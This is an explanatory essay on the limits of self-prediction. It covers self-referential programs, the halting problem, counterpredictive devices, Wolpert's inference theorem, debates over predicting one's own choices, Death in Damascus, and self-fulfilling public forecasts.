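A machine has no beliefs, but it can be in much the same position as the patient who will recover only if he doesn't expect to. For example, a machine could run an engineer's prediction program on a full description of itself, then light whichever lamp the program didn't predict. The machine would have to contain this description, which may seem impossible because the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

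A system cannot always predict itself, but for computer programs, at least, the reason is not that they can't hold the information they need. The philosopher Karl Popper argued partly for that kind of explanation in 1950. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reports that two of his three arguments were roughly that a predicting machine cannot describe its own describing, and cannot contain enough information about itself to predict its own future.

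### How a program can contain its own code

An instruction in English shows the trick:

Write out the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write out the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out exactly the same text, quotation included. The quoted sentence doesn't have to contain a quotation of itself, because the reader writes it twice, once with quotation marks and once without.

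Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* of 1938 extends the trick to any programming task. Suppose a computer can carry out a procedure h that turns the code of each program into the code of some program. Then some program e does the same thing as h(e) on every input. The proof constructs e as follows.

1. For any program x, let d(x) be the program that runs x on x's own code, treats the output as a new program, and runs that program on whatever input the user supplies.
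2. Let v be the program that takes the code of any x and outputs h(d(x)).
3. Let e be d(v). By step 1, e starts by running v on v's own code. By step 2, the output is h(d(v)), which is h(e). So e goes on to run h(e), and does whatever h(e) does.

To give a program access to its own code, we choose h so that h(x) is the program "do the task, with the code of x available as data". The theorem then guarantees a program e that does the task with its own code available. If the task is to run the engineer's program on that code and light the other lamp, e is the program for the contrary machine.

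A computer can't store the position of every atom in itself, since each bit of its memory consists of many atoms. But as Syrakos (2024) points out in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, it doesn't need to, because only the bits matter to what it computes. A deterministic program's code and input fix everything it will do, so a program that has both has all the information it needs to predict itself. If it still can't, the reason must be something other than missing information.

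### The halting argument

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually *halt* (stop running). Suppose someone claims that a program H can do this. We can then write a program D that takes any program's code and uses H to check whether that program would halt when run on its own code. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D halts.

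Now we run D on its own code. If H outputs that this run halts, D loops forever. If H outputs that it doesn't halt, D halts. H is wrong either way, and since D contains a copy of H, D's built-in predictor is wrong about D.

Turing's argument is about what a program will *ever* do. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does, but if it never halts, no amount of running can prove this. Syrakos compares this to predicting whether an immortal person will ever say "abibliophobia". If a simulation of the next thousand years doesn't include the word, the person might still say it in year 1,001.

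To prove by this route that something else is uncomputable, one has to show that anyone who could compute it could also solve the halting problem. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, omits that step. The paper is about *chaotic* systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error ε, the error grows at a rate λ, and we can tolerate an error of δ, the forecast is useful for a time of about

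T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

Measuring ten times more precisely therefore adds only a fixed amount of time. This much is standard, but Ganguly also makes a new claim, that no reasoning program can work out its own T for every chaotic system. In the proof sketch, Ganguly asserts a connection with the halting problem without constructing one, and also appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But a theory that can't prove its own consistency may still prove a great deal about the accuracy of a particular forecast. The claim may be true, since some chaotic systems can carry out any computation, but the paper doesn't prove it.

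### Predictors with a deadline

A predictor can still fail when the question is what a machine will do by a deadline, rather than whether it will ever do something. Suppose a predictor always answers within a million steps. The contrary machine runs it and lights the lamp it didn't name, soon after the millionth step. A slower predictor could simulate this whole run and name the right lamp, but the fast one can't, because the machine acts only after the fast predictor has answered.

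*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for laboratory experiments. The predictor takes a description of an experiment and must forecast the result within a fixed number of steps. If the equipment lets an experiment run the predictor on the experiment's own description and use the forecast to adjust a control before the result comes in, then every such predictor gets the result of at least one experiment wrong.

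Their example sends a single photon through an interferometer, an instrument that splits a beam of light between two paths and recombines them. A controller shifts the light on one path so that, in the ideal case, the photon is certain to reach whichever of two detectors the predictor didn't name. This doesn't depend on quantum uncertainty, and an ordinary computer could do the same. Picking an answer at random doesn't help the predictor, because the controller responds to the answer it actually gives.

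The proof is sound within its scope, which Wani and colleagues state carefully. They propose the photon experiment but report no measurements, and they say that the limit concerns the worst case. A predictor could fail on the one experiment designed to defeat it and be right about nearly all others. They also recommend "Gödel-safe" designs, in which no analysis of the running experiment's description can affect that experiment's result. Engineers can still use the analysis for records or for later runs. Current quantum error-correction systems already meet this condition, because they respond to measurements and not to their own code. A Gödel-safe design rules out the contrary experiment, but it doesn't by itself make the predictor accurate.

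### Why simulating oneself gives no head start

A machine that isn't contrary can still have trouble predicting itself. Suppose it starts simulating itself step by step at 11:00 to find out by 11:30 which lamp it will light at noon. Simulating a step takes at least as long as performing it, so the simulation can't reach the noon step before noon. The simulation must also include the half hour the machine spends simulating itself, so the simulated machine must run a simulation of itself too, and so must the machine inside that one.

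Syrakos describes a further difficulty if the machine has to act on its prediction. To simulate the moment when it acts, it needs the result of the prediction, which it hasn't reached yet. It could assume a result, simulate the rest, and correct the assumption if it is wrong. But if the machine always does the opposite of what it predicts, each correction produces the opposite error, and the answer alternates for ever, as the truth value of the Liar sentence does under revision.

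Syrakos also argues that a computer can predict its own future state only if it is idle. Suppose that after running for any time t, a computer has worked out its state at time 2t. Its state at 2t will contain its prediction for 4t, which will contain its prediction for 8t, and so on. Its finite memory would then hold its whole endless future, which Syrakos considers impossible unless nothing ever changes.

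That conclusion is too strong, because a finite memory can represent an endless future that repeats itself. A clock with a second dial set an hour ahead is an example. The clock is never idle, and the second dial always shows correctly where the hands of the first will be in an hour. We can also work out from the second dial what it will show in an hour, since that is always one hour later than what it shows now.

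Other systems can predict themselves because there is a shortcut to the result. A program that is about to add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time can first multiply 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halve the product. It then has the total, 500,000,500,000, long before the addition finishes.

The physicist Seth Lloyd argues that people think they are free because they have no general way to find out what they will decide that is simpler than deciding. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, replies that a shortcut wouldn't remove the problem, because someone who quickly worked out what she was going to decide could treat the result as one more consideration and decide otherwise. The reply is correct for people inclined to defy predictions, but the lack of a shortcut is also an obstacle for people who aren't.

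### A box with two lights

The same problem arises without any simulation. Ismael describes a box that flashes red if someone enters the prediction "green" and flashes green if someone enters "red". This *counterpredictive device*, which does the opposite of any prediction it receives, would be easy to build.

Suppose the universe is *deterministic*, meaning that its complete state at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the forces and the position of everything in such a universe and could calculate the universe's entire future. If this intelligence had to enter its prediction into the box, the prediction would be wrong. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*.

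Much of the debate goes back to Michael Scriven, who in 1965 presented a similar case as a limit on predicting human beings. Nobody tells Scriven's contrary person the prediction. Instead, the person has the same information and reasoning ability as the predictor, works out what the prediction will be, and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information must either imply a false prediction or imply none at all. (Donald MacKay used related arguments to defend free choice.)

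Rummens and Cuypers reject Scriven's conclusion. They argue that in a deterministic universe, complete information does imply what the person will do. The predictor runs into trouble because working out an answer is itself an event in that universe and has its own effects. They also point out that the argument isn't specific to humans, since a simple circuit can also do the opposite of what is predicted.

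Other philosophers thought that the outcome depended on speed. If the predictor keeps recalculating and the contrary person keeps responding, the faster of the two should win. Rummens and Cuypers answer that a real prediction has to come some definite time before the act. A predictor that waits until no response is possible has hardly predicted anything. If the prediction comes at 11.59 for a light that flashes at noon, the box that controls the light has time to respond.

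Their own explanation distinguishes two kinds of predictability. *Embedded* predictability means that something inside the universe can predict all its future events. *External* predictability means that an observer outside the universe, whose predictions don't affect it, could do so. Let P be the embedded predictor's answer and A the box's response, each of them 0 or 1. The initial state and the laws fix both P and A. A correct prediction also requires P to equal A, which adds a third condition on two quantities that are already fixed. The three conditions aren't guaranteed to be compatible, and here they conflict because the box makes A the opposite of P.

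The external observer's prediction, P\*, is not an event in the universe, so it is a third quantity that can match A. Suppose the embedded predictor finds no correct answer and enters 0 by default. The box responds with 1, and the external observer correctly predicts 1. The embedded predictor can work this out too, but can't use it to predict correctly, because if it entered 1, the box would respond with 0.

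A predictor inside the universe can therefore still be right. A woman who enters "green" into the box can correctly write "red" in her private notebook, because she knows what the box will do. She just can't enter a correct prediction into the box itself.

### Which assumption has to go

Philosophers still disagree about what rules out Laplace's intelligence. The following statements each seem possible, but they can't all be true together:

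1. The laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at some past time fix what the box will do.
2. A predictor inside the universe has correct information about that state.
3. The predictor also has the correct laws.
4. The predictor correctly calculates what follows from them.
5. Someone enters the result into the box, and the box works properly.

In the 2019 paper, Ismael denies that a predictor inside the universe could know the complete state. In Newton's physics, a list of past events fixes what happens next only if it is complete, because a missing object might be exerting a force. A predictor can keep adding to the list, but can never observe that nothing is missing. Relativity adds another reason. Sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach us, so the light of a solar flare at 11.51 arrives between 11.59 and noon. The flare could affect the box before the box flashes,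 but nobody on Earth could have known about the flare at 11.59.

These limits on knowledge don't explain why the prediction fails. A solar flare will rarely change which light comes on, and anyone who has looked at the wiring knows how the box will respond to either message. The second part of Ismael's solution comes closer. The prediction is one of the causes of the event it is about, so it can interfere with that event even if the predictor has complete information.

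Dorst objects in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor doesn't need to *know* the complete state, because a lucky guess would create the same puzzle. Suppose Avi has guessed the laws and the complete state of the universe at some past moment. Her colleague Trey plans to build a counterpredictive box, use her guess to calculate what it will do, and enter the result into it. If he carries out the plan without a mistake, her guess must be wrong, and any revision of it would have been wrong too. She therefore has a reason to talk him out of it, although her guess is about things settled long ago.

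Dorst prefers an earlier solution from Ismael's *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), which denies that the predictor could have the correct laws. It relies on a *Humean* view, named after David Hume, on which the laws of nature only summarise everything that happens, including in the future, and don't make any of it happen. Dorst compares the laws to a melody, which depends on all its notes. The events they summarise include the prediction and the box's response. If Trey derives a prediction from Avi's supposed laws and the box falsifies it, those can't have been the laws.

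This solution explains why even a guess must fail, but Dorst concedes that it works only if future events don't yet exist, since otherwise there would already be a fact about what the complete summary is. That view of time is hard to reconcile with relativity.

Avi's case also has a simpler explanation. In a deterministic universe, the past state she is trying to guess also determines what she guesses and whether Trey carries out his plan. Some past states may lead to a correct guess, and others to Trey's success, but none can lead to both. If Trey succeeds, Avi learns something about which past state was actual, but no later event caused her guess to be wrong.

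Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof. According to *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2024), Gijsbers argues that even an observer outside the universe has to follow some procedure to make a prediction. If the system inside the universe can carry out the same procedure, it can do the opposite of what was predicted. The prediction then fails even if the observer never reveals it.

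This seems right about systems that can run a copy of the predictor, and it shows that Rummens and Cuypers's external observer needs a more careful definition. But it doesn't explain cases like the box with two lights, whose response to either message we can easily work out. The box shares the diagonal construction with Turing's proof, but involves no question that a computer can't answer. Takács reports that Rummens dismissed the appeal to Turing as an artificial construction with no bearing on human agents.

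Takács agrees with Gijsbers and goes further, claiming that no physical agent can predict itself at all. In the supporting example, a computer has complete data about Peter's brain and shows him a prediction of his decision. Reading it changes his brain, so the prediction may no longer hold. The example doesn't show that the prediction must fail, because Peter could read that he will have coffee and then have it. And if the data were really complete, they already included the screen and the fact that he would read it. The prediction must fail only if Peter would act against any prediction he was shown.

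The remaining view is that none of the five assumptions is false in itself, but they cannot all be true together. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, describe someone who says, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow", and adds that hearing this will make you choose not to have eggs. The two claims contradict each other, and we don't need a theory of physics or of knowledge to see why.

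Syrakos imagines a physics exam in which a student holds a pencil one metre above the ground while a timer runs. The student has to predict what the timer will show when the pencil lands, and must give the answer by holding the pencil for that many seconds before letting go. The fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so if the student predicts 2 seconds, the pencil will land at about 2.45. No answer can be right, but this is because of the exam's rules, not because falling pencils are unpredictable.

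This last view seems the best of the five for the box with two lights. Dorst replies that we should still prefer an explanation of the impossibility if we can find one, as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows *why* a theorem is true. But the response function provides that explanation. It turns each prediction into its opposite, so it has no fixed point, whether the predictor knows, guesses or calculates. The deflationary view can lead us to underestimate how often people are in the student's position without having agreed to any odd rules. For example, an election forecaster whose forecasts affect turnout can't choose to make only forecasts that nobody hears.

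### Wolpert's theorem

Even without a contrary box, a predictor cannot answer some questions correctly. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael imagines a computer that stores every known fact and displays its answers on a screen. Someone asks it whether its answer to this very question will be "no". If the computer displays "no", the correct answer was yes, and if it displays "yes", the correct answer was no. Any other computer could answer correctly, and so could this one at any other time.

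The physicist David Wolpert turned this into a general theorem in 2008. He defines an *inference device* as anything we can set up to answer a yes-or-no question, such as a computer, a measuring instrument or a person with a notebook. A device can infer a fact about the world if, for each possible value of that fact, we can set it up to answer correctly whether the fact has that value. Wolpert proved that no device can infer everything, because none can infer the opposite of its own answer. To do so, it would have to answer correctly whether its answer will be no, and both yes and no would be wrong.

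He also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if we can set up each of them independently of the other. Suppose we set up the first to answer "Will the second device's answer be yes?" and the second to answer "Will the first device's answer be no?" The first is correct only if the two answers match, and the second is correct only if they differ, so they cannot both be correct.

The theorem doesn't assume that the universe is deterministic, that the device is a computer or that its speed is limited. It therefore covers far more cases than Turing's proof, but it establishes less about each one. It shows only that for every device there is at least one question it can't answer correctly, and that question may be as contrived as the one on the screen.

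### How often feedback rules out a correct answer

Rummens and Cuypers acknowledge that some devices can be given a correct prediction of what they will do. A "fatalist" device does whatever the prediction states, so every prediction it receives is correct. They also discuss Alvin Goldman's idea of a universe in which a man reads a book telling the full story of his life, and reading it makes none of it false. They accept that such a universe is possible but regard it as a quirk, since every passage would have to remain true after he read it. In general, they say, no prediction will be correct when the act depends on it.

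A simple count suggests otherwise, at least for single predictions. A device that responds to a yes-or-no prediction can follow only four fixed rules: do what the prediction states, do the opposite, always do the act, or never do it. Only "do the opposite" leaves no correct prediction. If there are n possible outcomes, there are nⁿ rules, and (n − 1)ⁿ of them have no fixed point. The share with no correct prediction is therefore

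(1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

which is 25 per cent for two outcomes, about 35 per cent for ten, and never more than about 37 per cent. Most possible rules leave at least one correct answer. Nature and people don't pick their rules at random, of course, so the count can't tell us how common contrary systems really are.

The arguments show that no predictor is right in every possible case where its answer can affect what it predicts, but it doesn't follow that most, or even many, self-predictions fail.

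A phone that estimates its remaining battery life is predicting its own behavior, and making the estimate uses a little power. The estimate can still be accurate because the effect is tiny and the designers can allow for it. But if the owner sees "20 minutes left", dims the screen and gets 40 minutes, the estimate is wrong because the owner saw it, like the forecast of the woman who expected to give in. Only a study of phone owners could show how often they respond this way.

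## Whether one can predict a choice while making it

The phone's estimate went wrong because its owner hadn't chosen yet, and seeing the estimate affected her choice. People also try to predict their own choices themselves. Some philosophers have concluded that nobody can predict a choice while making it, and others that making a choice already involves predicting it.

### A forecast the chooser need not believe

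Donald MacKay, a British physicist who went on to study the brain, argued in the journal *Mind* in 1960 that people's choices are open to them even if their brains are as mechanical as clockwork. He also wrote a short note on the subject, *Logical Indeterminacy and Freewill* (1960).

Suppose a scientist scans Ana's brain while she reads a menu, and calculates that she will order soup. MacKay assumes that any change in what a person believes involves some change in her brain. The scientist's calculation starts from a brain state in which Ana has no belief about the forecast. If she came to believe it, her brain would be in a different state and the calculation would no longer apply. The scientist is right to accept the forecast, so long as Ana doesn't. But Ana makes no mistake by not believing it, because it is correct only if she doesn't.

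The scientist could allow for this effect by looking for a fixed point, a forecast that would be correct if the person choosing believed it. MacKay answered that if such a forecast is correct only when she believes it, she also makes no mistake by rejecting it.

The main objection is that this argument concerns only what Ana is obliged to believe and doesn't make her future any less fixed. If her brain works like clockwork, its past state and surroundings also determine whether she hears the forecast, whether she believes it and what she then eats. A scientist who doesn't tell her the forecast could then be right every time. Defeating forecasts also doesn't show that Ana is free, since a counterpredictive device such as the box with two lights defeats them in the same way and nobody thinks it has free will.

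MacKay also draws a conclusion about choices from a premise about brains. Ana may order the soup even if she believes the forecast, just as Peter could read that he would have coffee and then have it. In that case, "soup" is correct whether or not she believes it, and she would be wrong to reject it.

David Velleman's related account of *epistemic freedom* starts from forecasts that come true because the chooser adopts them. As Holton, in *Free Will XV*, explains, Velleman treats an intention as a self-fulfilling belief. Ana believes that she will order the salad, and she orders it as a result of believing this. Had she believed that she would order the soup, that would have come true instead. Before she makes up her mind, she can therefore affirm either and be right, even if the laws of nature allow only one outcome. Both firm forecasts are fixed points for her. (A decision theory called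 FixDT has agents choose among such points.)

In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes groups Velleman's account with those of James Joyce and Jenann Ismael, who also explain why decisions seem free by saying that evidence doesn't constrain some of our beliefs. But the man who took "I always give in" as a verdict on his character feels trapped, even though he has the same response function as Ana. He thinks his record supports only one forecast. To feel free in Velleman's way, he would also have to know that the other forecast would come true if he adopted it.

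### Credences about one's own options

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people who are deliberating should have no credences about which of their present options they will choose. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the same thesis. It allows Ana to have credences about what other people will choose and, on Levi's version, about what she will choose next week. Levi also holds a weaker thesis, that Ana can't be certain which of her options she will choose while she is still deliberating.

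Their best-known argument is about betting. If Ana's credence in rain is 0.6, she should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and up to $6 for one that pays $10. Only the ratio of price to prize matters. This ratio, called her *betting rate*, is a standard measure of her credence.

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* reconstructs Spohn's reasons for thinking that the ratio of a bet's price to its prize can't measure a person's credence about her own acts. Suppose Ana prefers white wine to red, and would drink red only if she gained more than $4. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she drinks red. She should buy it and drink red, because she gains $5. She should turn down a ticket that costs $4 and pays $6, because she would gain only $2. Both tickets cost two-thirds of their prize, so the ratio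 doesn't determine which tickets she buys and can't measure her credence that she will drink red.

Levi's version treats the bet and the wine as a single decision. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if Ana drinks white, which she prefers anyway. If she buys it and drinks white, she profits at any price below $10 and breaks even at $10. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1, and if betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will drink white. By the weaker thesis, red is then no longer one of her options. The same reasoning would remove every option that a rational person should reject, so rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that Ana has these credences. He claims only that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, not that having them would be incoherent.

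Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to take a package without being willing to take each part of it. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Similarly, Ana would be unwise to pay $10 for a $10 ticket if she might still drink red. Levi replies that Ana can't have this doubt, because buying the ticket and drinking white is a single option under her control. If we consider the bet separately, we are no longer describing someone who is deciding what to drink.

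Levi may be right about that, but the conclusion depends on identifying credences with betting rates. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives an example without deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. He had the earlier confidence even though the bet can't measure it. Joyce similarly concludes that credences about one's own acts are hard to measure, but not that they are incoherent.

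Rabinowicz describes a way to measure people's credences about their own choices in principle. Ana is asked to agree to a price for a ticket that pays $10 if she drinks red, without any idea whether she will buy or sell it. If her credence in red is 0.3, the ticket is worth $3 to her. At any other price, she would expect to lose money either as buyer or as seller, so if she guards against the worst case, she agrees only to $3. The deal gives her no incentive to choose either wine, because she doesn't know which choice would make her money. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely have so little idea which side of a deal they will get.

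The thesis also has odd consequences. Suppose that at lunchtime Ana gives herself an even chance of drinking red that evening. When she opens the wine list at seven and starts to deliberate, she has to lose that credence, although she has learnt nothing that counts against it. Hájek points out that deliberating would also rule out credences about things other than the choice itself. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have any credence about whether she will worry.

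Spohn also argues that such credences have no use, because Ana should choose the wine she likes best, however likely she is to choose it. Rabinowicz answers that she might use them to save time, by giving little thought to unattractive options that she is unlikely to take. Joyce agrees with Spohn that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. According to Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Joyce instead uses these credences to help explain how deliberation causes action.

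Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the thesis as a claim about what it is rational to take into account while deliberating. This version is easier to defend, because Ana can have a credence without using it as a reason. It is close to what Joyce calls *evidential autonomy*, the principle that people deciding whether to do something may ignore evidence about how likely they are to do it. Liu and Price trace the principle to the way people normally answer questions about their own minds. If someone asks Ana whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window. If the waiter asks what she will have, she looks at the menu rather than reviewing her past choices. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, since Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief and Levi doesn't.

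That seems right about credences between 0 and 1, but there is also a substantive dispute about certainty. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) describes a woman thinking about adopting a child. Her closest friend is sure that she will decide to do it, and she trusts the friend's judgement completely. She is therefore certain that she will adopt, but she hasn't yet decided to, because she hasn't come to see the reasons as her friend expects her to. She can come to see them that way without forgetting or doubting the prediction, and if anything she will think how well her friend knows her.

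Hieronymi contrasts this with a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does. The outcome is uncertain, but the patient has nothing to decide. Deciding therefore requires that the outcome depend on the decision, not that it be uncertain. This is a good reply to Levi's weaker thesis, but it works only for people who would make the same choice after hearing it forecast. The contrary man would be wrong if he trusted such a friend's forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction? (2019)* claims that free agents' acts are not always predictable, even when the agents don't choose at random and the predictor has full information about them. This claim allows for both kinds of person.

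### Reasons that refer to the choice itself

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, reaches Spohn and Levi's thesis without using bets, by comparing choice with the Liar paradox. In his *irrational man* paradox, Adam can take either one or two boxes, each containing $10. Mr Z, whom Adam trusts completely, promises him a $100 bonus if he chooses irrationally.

Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam considers doing it to win the bonus. But giving up $10 to gain $100 is rational, so he wouldn't get the bonus. The same problem arises if he takes two boxes because he now thinks that is the irrational choice. If he gives up on the bonus and takes two boxes for the $20, taking one box seems irrational again, so it seems that it would win him the bonus. Whatever he chooses, he will immediately wish he had chosen differently.

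Gaifman argues that Adam should ignore the promise and take the $20. The promise still has meaning, because Mr Z would owe Adam $100 if Adam grabbed one box on a whim, believing it to be the worse choice. But Adam can't use the promise as a reason for his choice, much as Ana couldn't know "It's raining and you don't know it", although other people could.

The general rule, the *acyclicity principle*, is that a person's reasons for an act may refer to the act but not to her choosing it. "Two boxes contain more money" can be a reason, but "If I choose two boxes for the money, my choice will be rational" cannot. Gaifman makes an exception for choices that send a message to someone else. For example, Ana may meet a friend at the airport, even though the friend could easily take the train, to show that she chose to come. A credence about one's own choice refers to the choosing, so the principle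 excludes it from deliberation.

In his other main example, Eve is deciding whether to lend money to Clive. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting what people will do, warns her that Clive probably won't repay it, and adds that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 and her own 0.2. On Gaifman's figures, lending then has an expected value of −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's second prediction wrong and reduce Cassandra's weight to 0.7, which would raise the expected value of lending to 0.36, so Eve should lend. If she does, the prediction comes true, Cassandra's weight goes up and lending looks like a mistake again.

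Gaifman argues that Eve can't use Cassandra's advice to make a choice and also use that choice to grade Cassandra. Eve should refuse the loan and count the failed prediction against Cassandra next time. This is sensible, since Eve's choice has no effect on how well Cassandra understands Clive. The principle is less convincing when the choice is evidence about what the chooser needs to know.

### Death in Damascus

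In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a case in which a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Death, whose predictions are very reliable, has already predicted which he will do and will be waiting in that city, so the man survives only if the prediction is wrong.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Because he trusts the prediction, p is also his credence that Death will be in Aleppo. He survives in Damascus if Death is in Aleppo, so staying has an expected value of p. He survives in Aleppo if Death is in Damascus, so going has an expected value of 1 − p.

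| Credence that he will go | Value of staying | Value of going | Value of going if travel costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |

If he firmly intends to go or to stay, he should do the opposite. The two acts are equally good only when p, his probability of going, is 1/2. If the journey reduces the value of going by 0.2, going is worth 0.8 − p, and the acts are equally good at p = 0.4.

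These are the calculations of *causal decision theory*, which assumes that the man can no longer influence where Death is. *Evidential decision theory* values each act by what he should expect if he learnt he would do it. If the prediction is perfectly reliable, he should expect to die either way, so both acts are worth 0 and any travel cost is a reason to stay. His deliberation is then stable. Causal decision theory values both acts at 0.5 when p = 1/2, but this isn't his chance of survival, because he is sure he will die if he has complete faith in the prediction.

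Rabinowicz uses the case to argue for credences about one's own options, because they explain why the man's deliberation is unstable. Levi takes the opposite view of a similar puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put money in a box or left it empty, depending on what it expects the chooser to do. He argues that if such a puzzle requires credences about the chooser's options, it isn't a proper decision problem. But the man in Damascus must stay or leave even if his problem isn't a proper one. If he notices that he has already packed, he has evidence about where Death is likely to be, and it is hard to see why he should disregard it.

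### Switching for ever or settling by degrees

If the man considers only firm intentions, he will switch for ever between going and staying, and his intentions will have the same table as the Liar. Revision-theoretic accounts of choice, such as André Chapuis's, treat "rational" as circularly defined, since which act is rational can depend on which act the chooser takes to be rational. Neither of the man's options is stable under revision, so this approach explains the problem but doesn't recommend an act. It is also insensitive to most differences in cost. Even if the journey cost 0.9, a man who was certain to stay would do better to go. Staying becomes stable only when the cost is more than 1.

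In 1990 Brian Skyrms proposed that deliberation changes a person's credences gradually. The person works out how good each option is given her current credences, becomes somewhat more confident that she will take the better ones, and then works out the values again. A simplified rule shows the effect. Suppose that in each round, the man raises p by a quarter of the amount by which going is better than staying, or lowers it if going is worse. With the travel cost, this amount is (0.8 − p) − p, so

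new p = p + ¼(0.8 − 2p) = 0.5p + 0.2.

If his credence starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.65, then 0.525, then about 0.46, then about 0.43. Each round halves its distance from 0.4.

He settles only because he changes p by just part of the difference each time. If he changed it by the whole difference, the new credence would be 0.8 − p. Starting from 0.6, he would alternate between 0.2 and 0.6 forever, although 0.4 would still be a fixed point. So a balanced credence may exist even if the person never reaches it.

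Even if his credence that he will go to Aleppo settles at 0.4, he must still end up in one city or the other. Frank Arntzenius treats having such credences at the end of deliberation as a *mixed decision*. Joyce holds that the man may then pick either city, since he judges them equally good. But once he sets out for Aleppo, his credence that he is going there rises towards 1, and he will wish he had stayed. Gradual deliberation takes account of the travel cost and gives a more believable picture of how people's leanings change, but it doesn't explain how a leaning becomes an act. Tossing a coin whose result Death couldn't predict would help the man more, since it would give him a real half-chance of survival.

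### Intentions as predictions

Joyce, following Velleman, has an account of that last step for ordinary decisions. As Ana comes to prefer the salad, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Her belief is self-fulfilling, so becoming more confident gives her more evidence that she is right. On most other subjects, becoming more confident of something because she prefers it would be wishful thinking. The account explains how she can tell the waiter what she will eat without first studying her eating habits.

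Hieronymi thinks that we answer different questions when we predict and when we decide. A tennis player may expect to lose because her opponent is better, or because she has decided to throw the match. In the first case her reasons are evidence that she will lose, and in the second they are reasons for losing, such as saving her strength. Even if she is certain that she will decide to lose, she still has to decide. Velleman could accept much of this, since on his account an intention is not a belief that one forms by weighing prior evidence.

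Weakness of will is a harder problem for the view that intentions are predictions. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning (2020)* describes a man with a windfall who says he will probably gamble it away, though he agrees that it would be better to save it. He explains that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. There is something wrong with speculating about his own conduct in this way, but he doesn't seem to have formed an intention to gamble. Velleman can say that the gambler's belief isn't an intention, because the gambler doesn't think that having it will cause him to gamble.

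This reply doesn't work for the man who gives in because he expects to. Suppose he realises that this is why he gives in. He now believes that he will give in as a result of that very belief, which is how Holton describes an intention on Velleman's account. Yet he hasn't decided to give in, and he wishes he wouldn't. Joyce can deny that the man's belief is an intention, because Joyce holds that an intention also has a part that resembles a desire. But then an intention is more than a prediction that one makes true.

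The opposite case is just as awkward. The woman with the persistent relatives resolves to refuse the third request next week, although she knows she has given in nine times out of ten. She seems to intend to refuse, but her record gives her little reason to believe she will. She can't use evidential autonomy to ignore that record, because Joyce restricts it to acts that a person is deciding on now and thinks depend only on this decision. When the third request comes, she will have to decide again.

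The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a person can ask of her own future conduct, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by treating her future self as if it were someone else. The woman has good reason to ask, because if she expects to give in, she can sensibly arrange for a taxi to collect her before her relatives ask a third time. She then won't find out whether she would have given in.

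## Predictions that stay true after they are believed

The woman with the persistent relatives may want a forecast of her own conduct that will still be right once she believes it. Such a forecast is a fixed point of her response function, a credence p for which b(p) = p. This raises four separate questions: whether she has a fixed point, whether she has only one, whether she could find it, and whether she would be glad to have it.

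### Public forecasts that come true

Economists faced the problem before anyone applied it to a single mind. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that people would react to any authoritative published forecast and thereby change the outcome, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*.

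Two papers published in 1954 looked for a forecast that equals the result it brings about. Grunberg and Modigliani considered price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can draw voters to the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the expected loser (an underdog effect).

Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and loses half a point for every point the published forecast is above 50. A pollster who announces 60 will be wrong, because the candidate will get 55. But if the pollster announces 56⅔, the candidate loses 3⅓ points and gets 56⅔.

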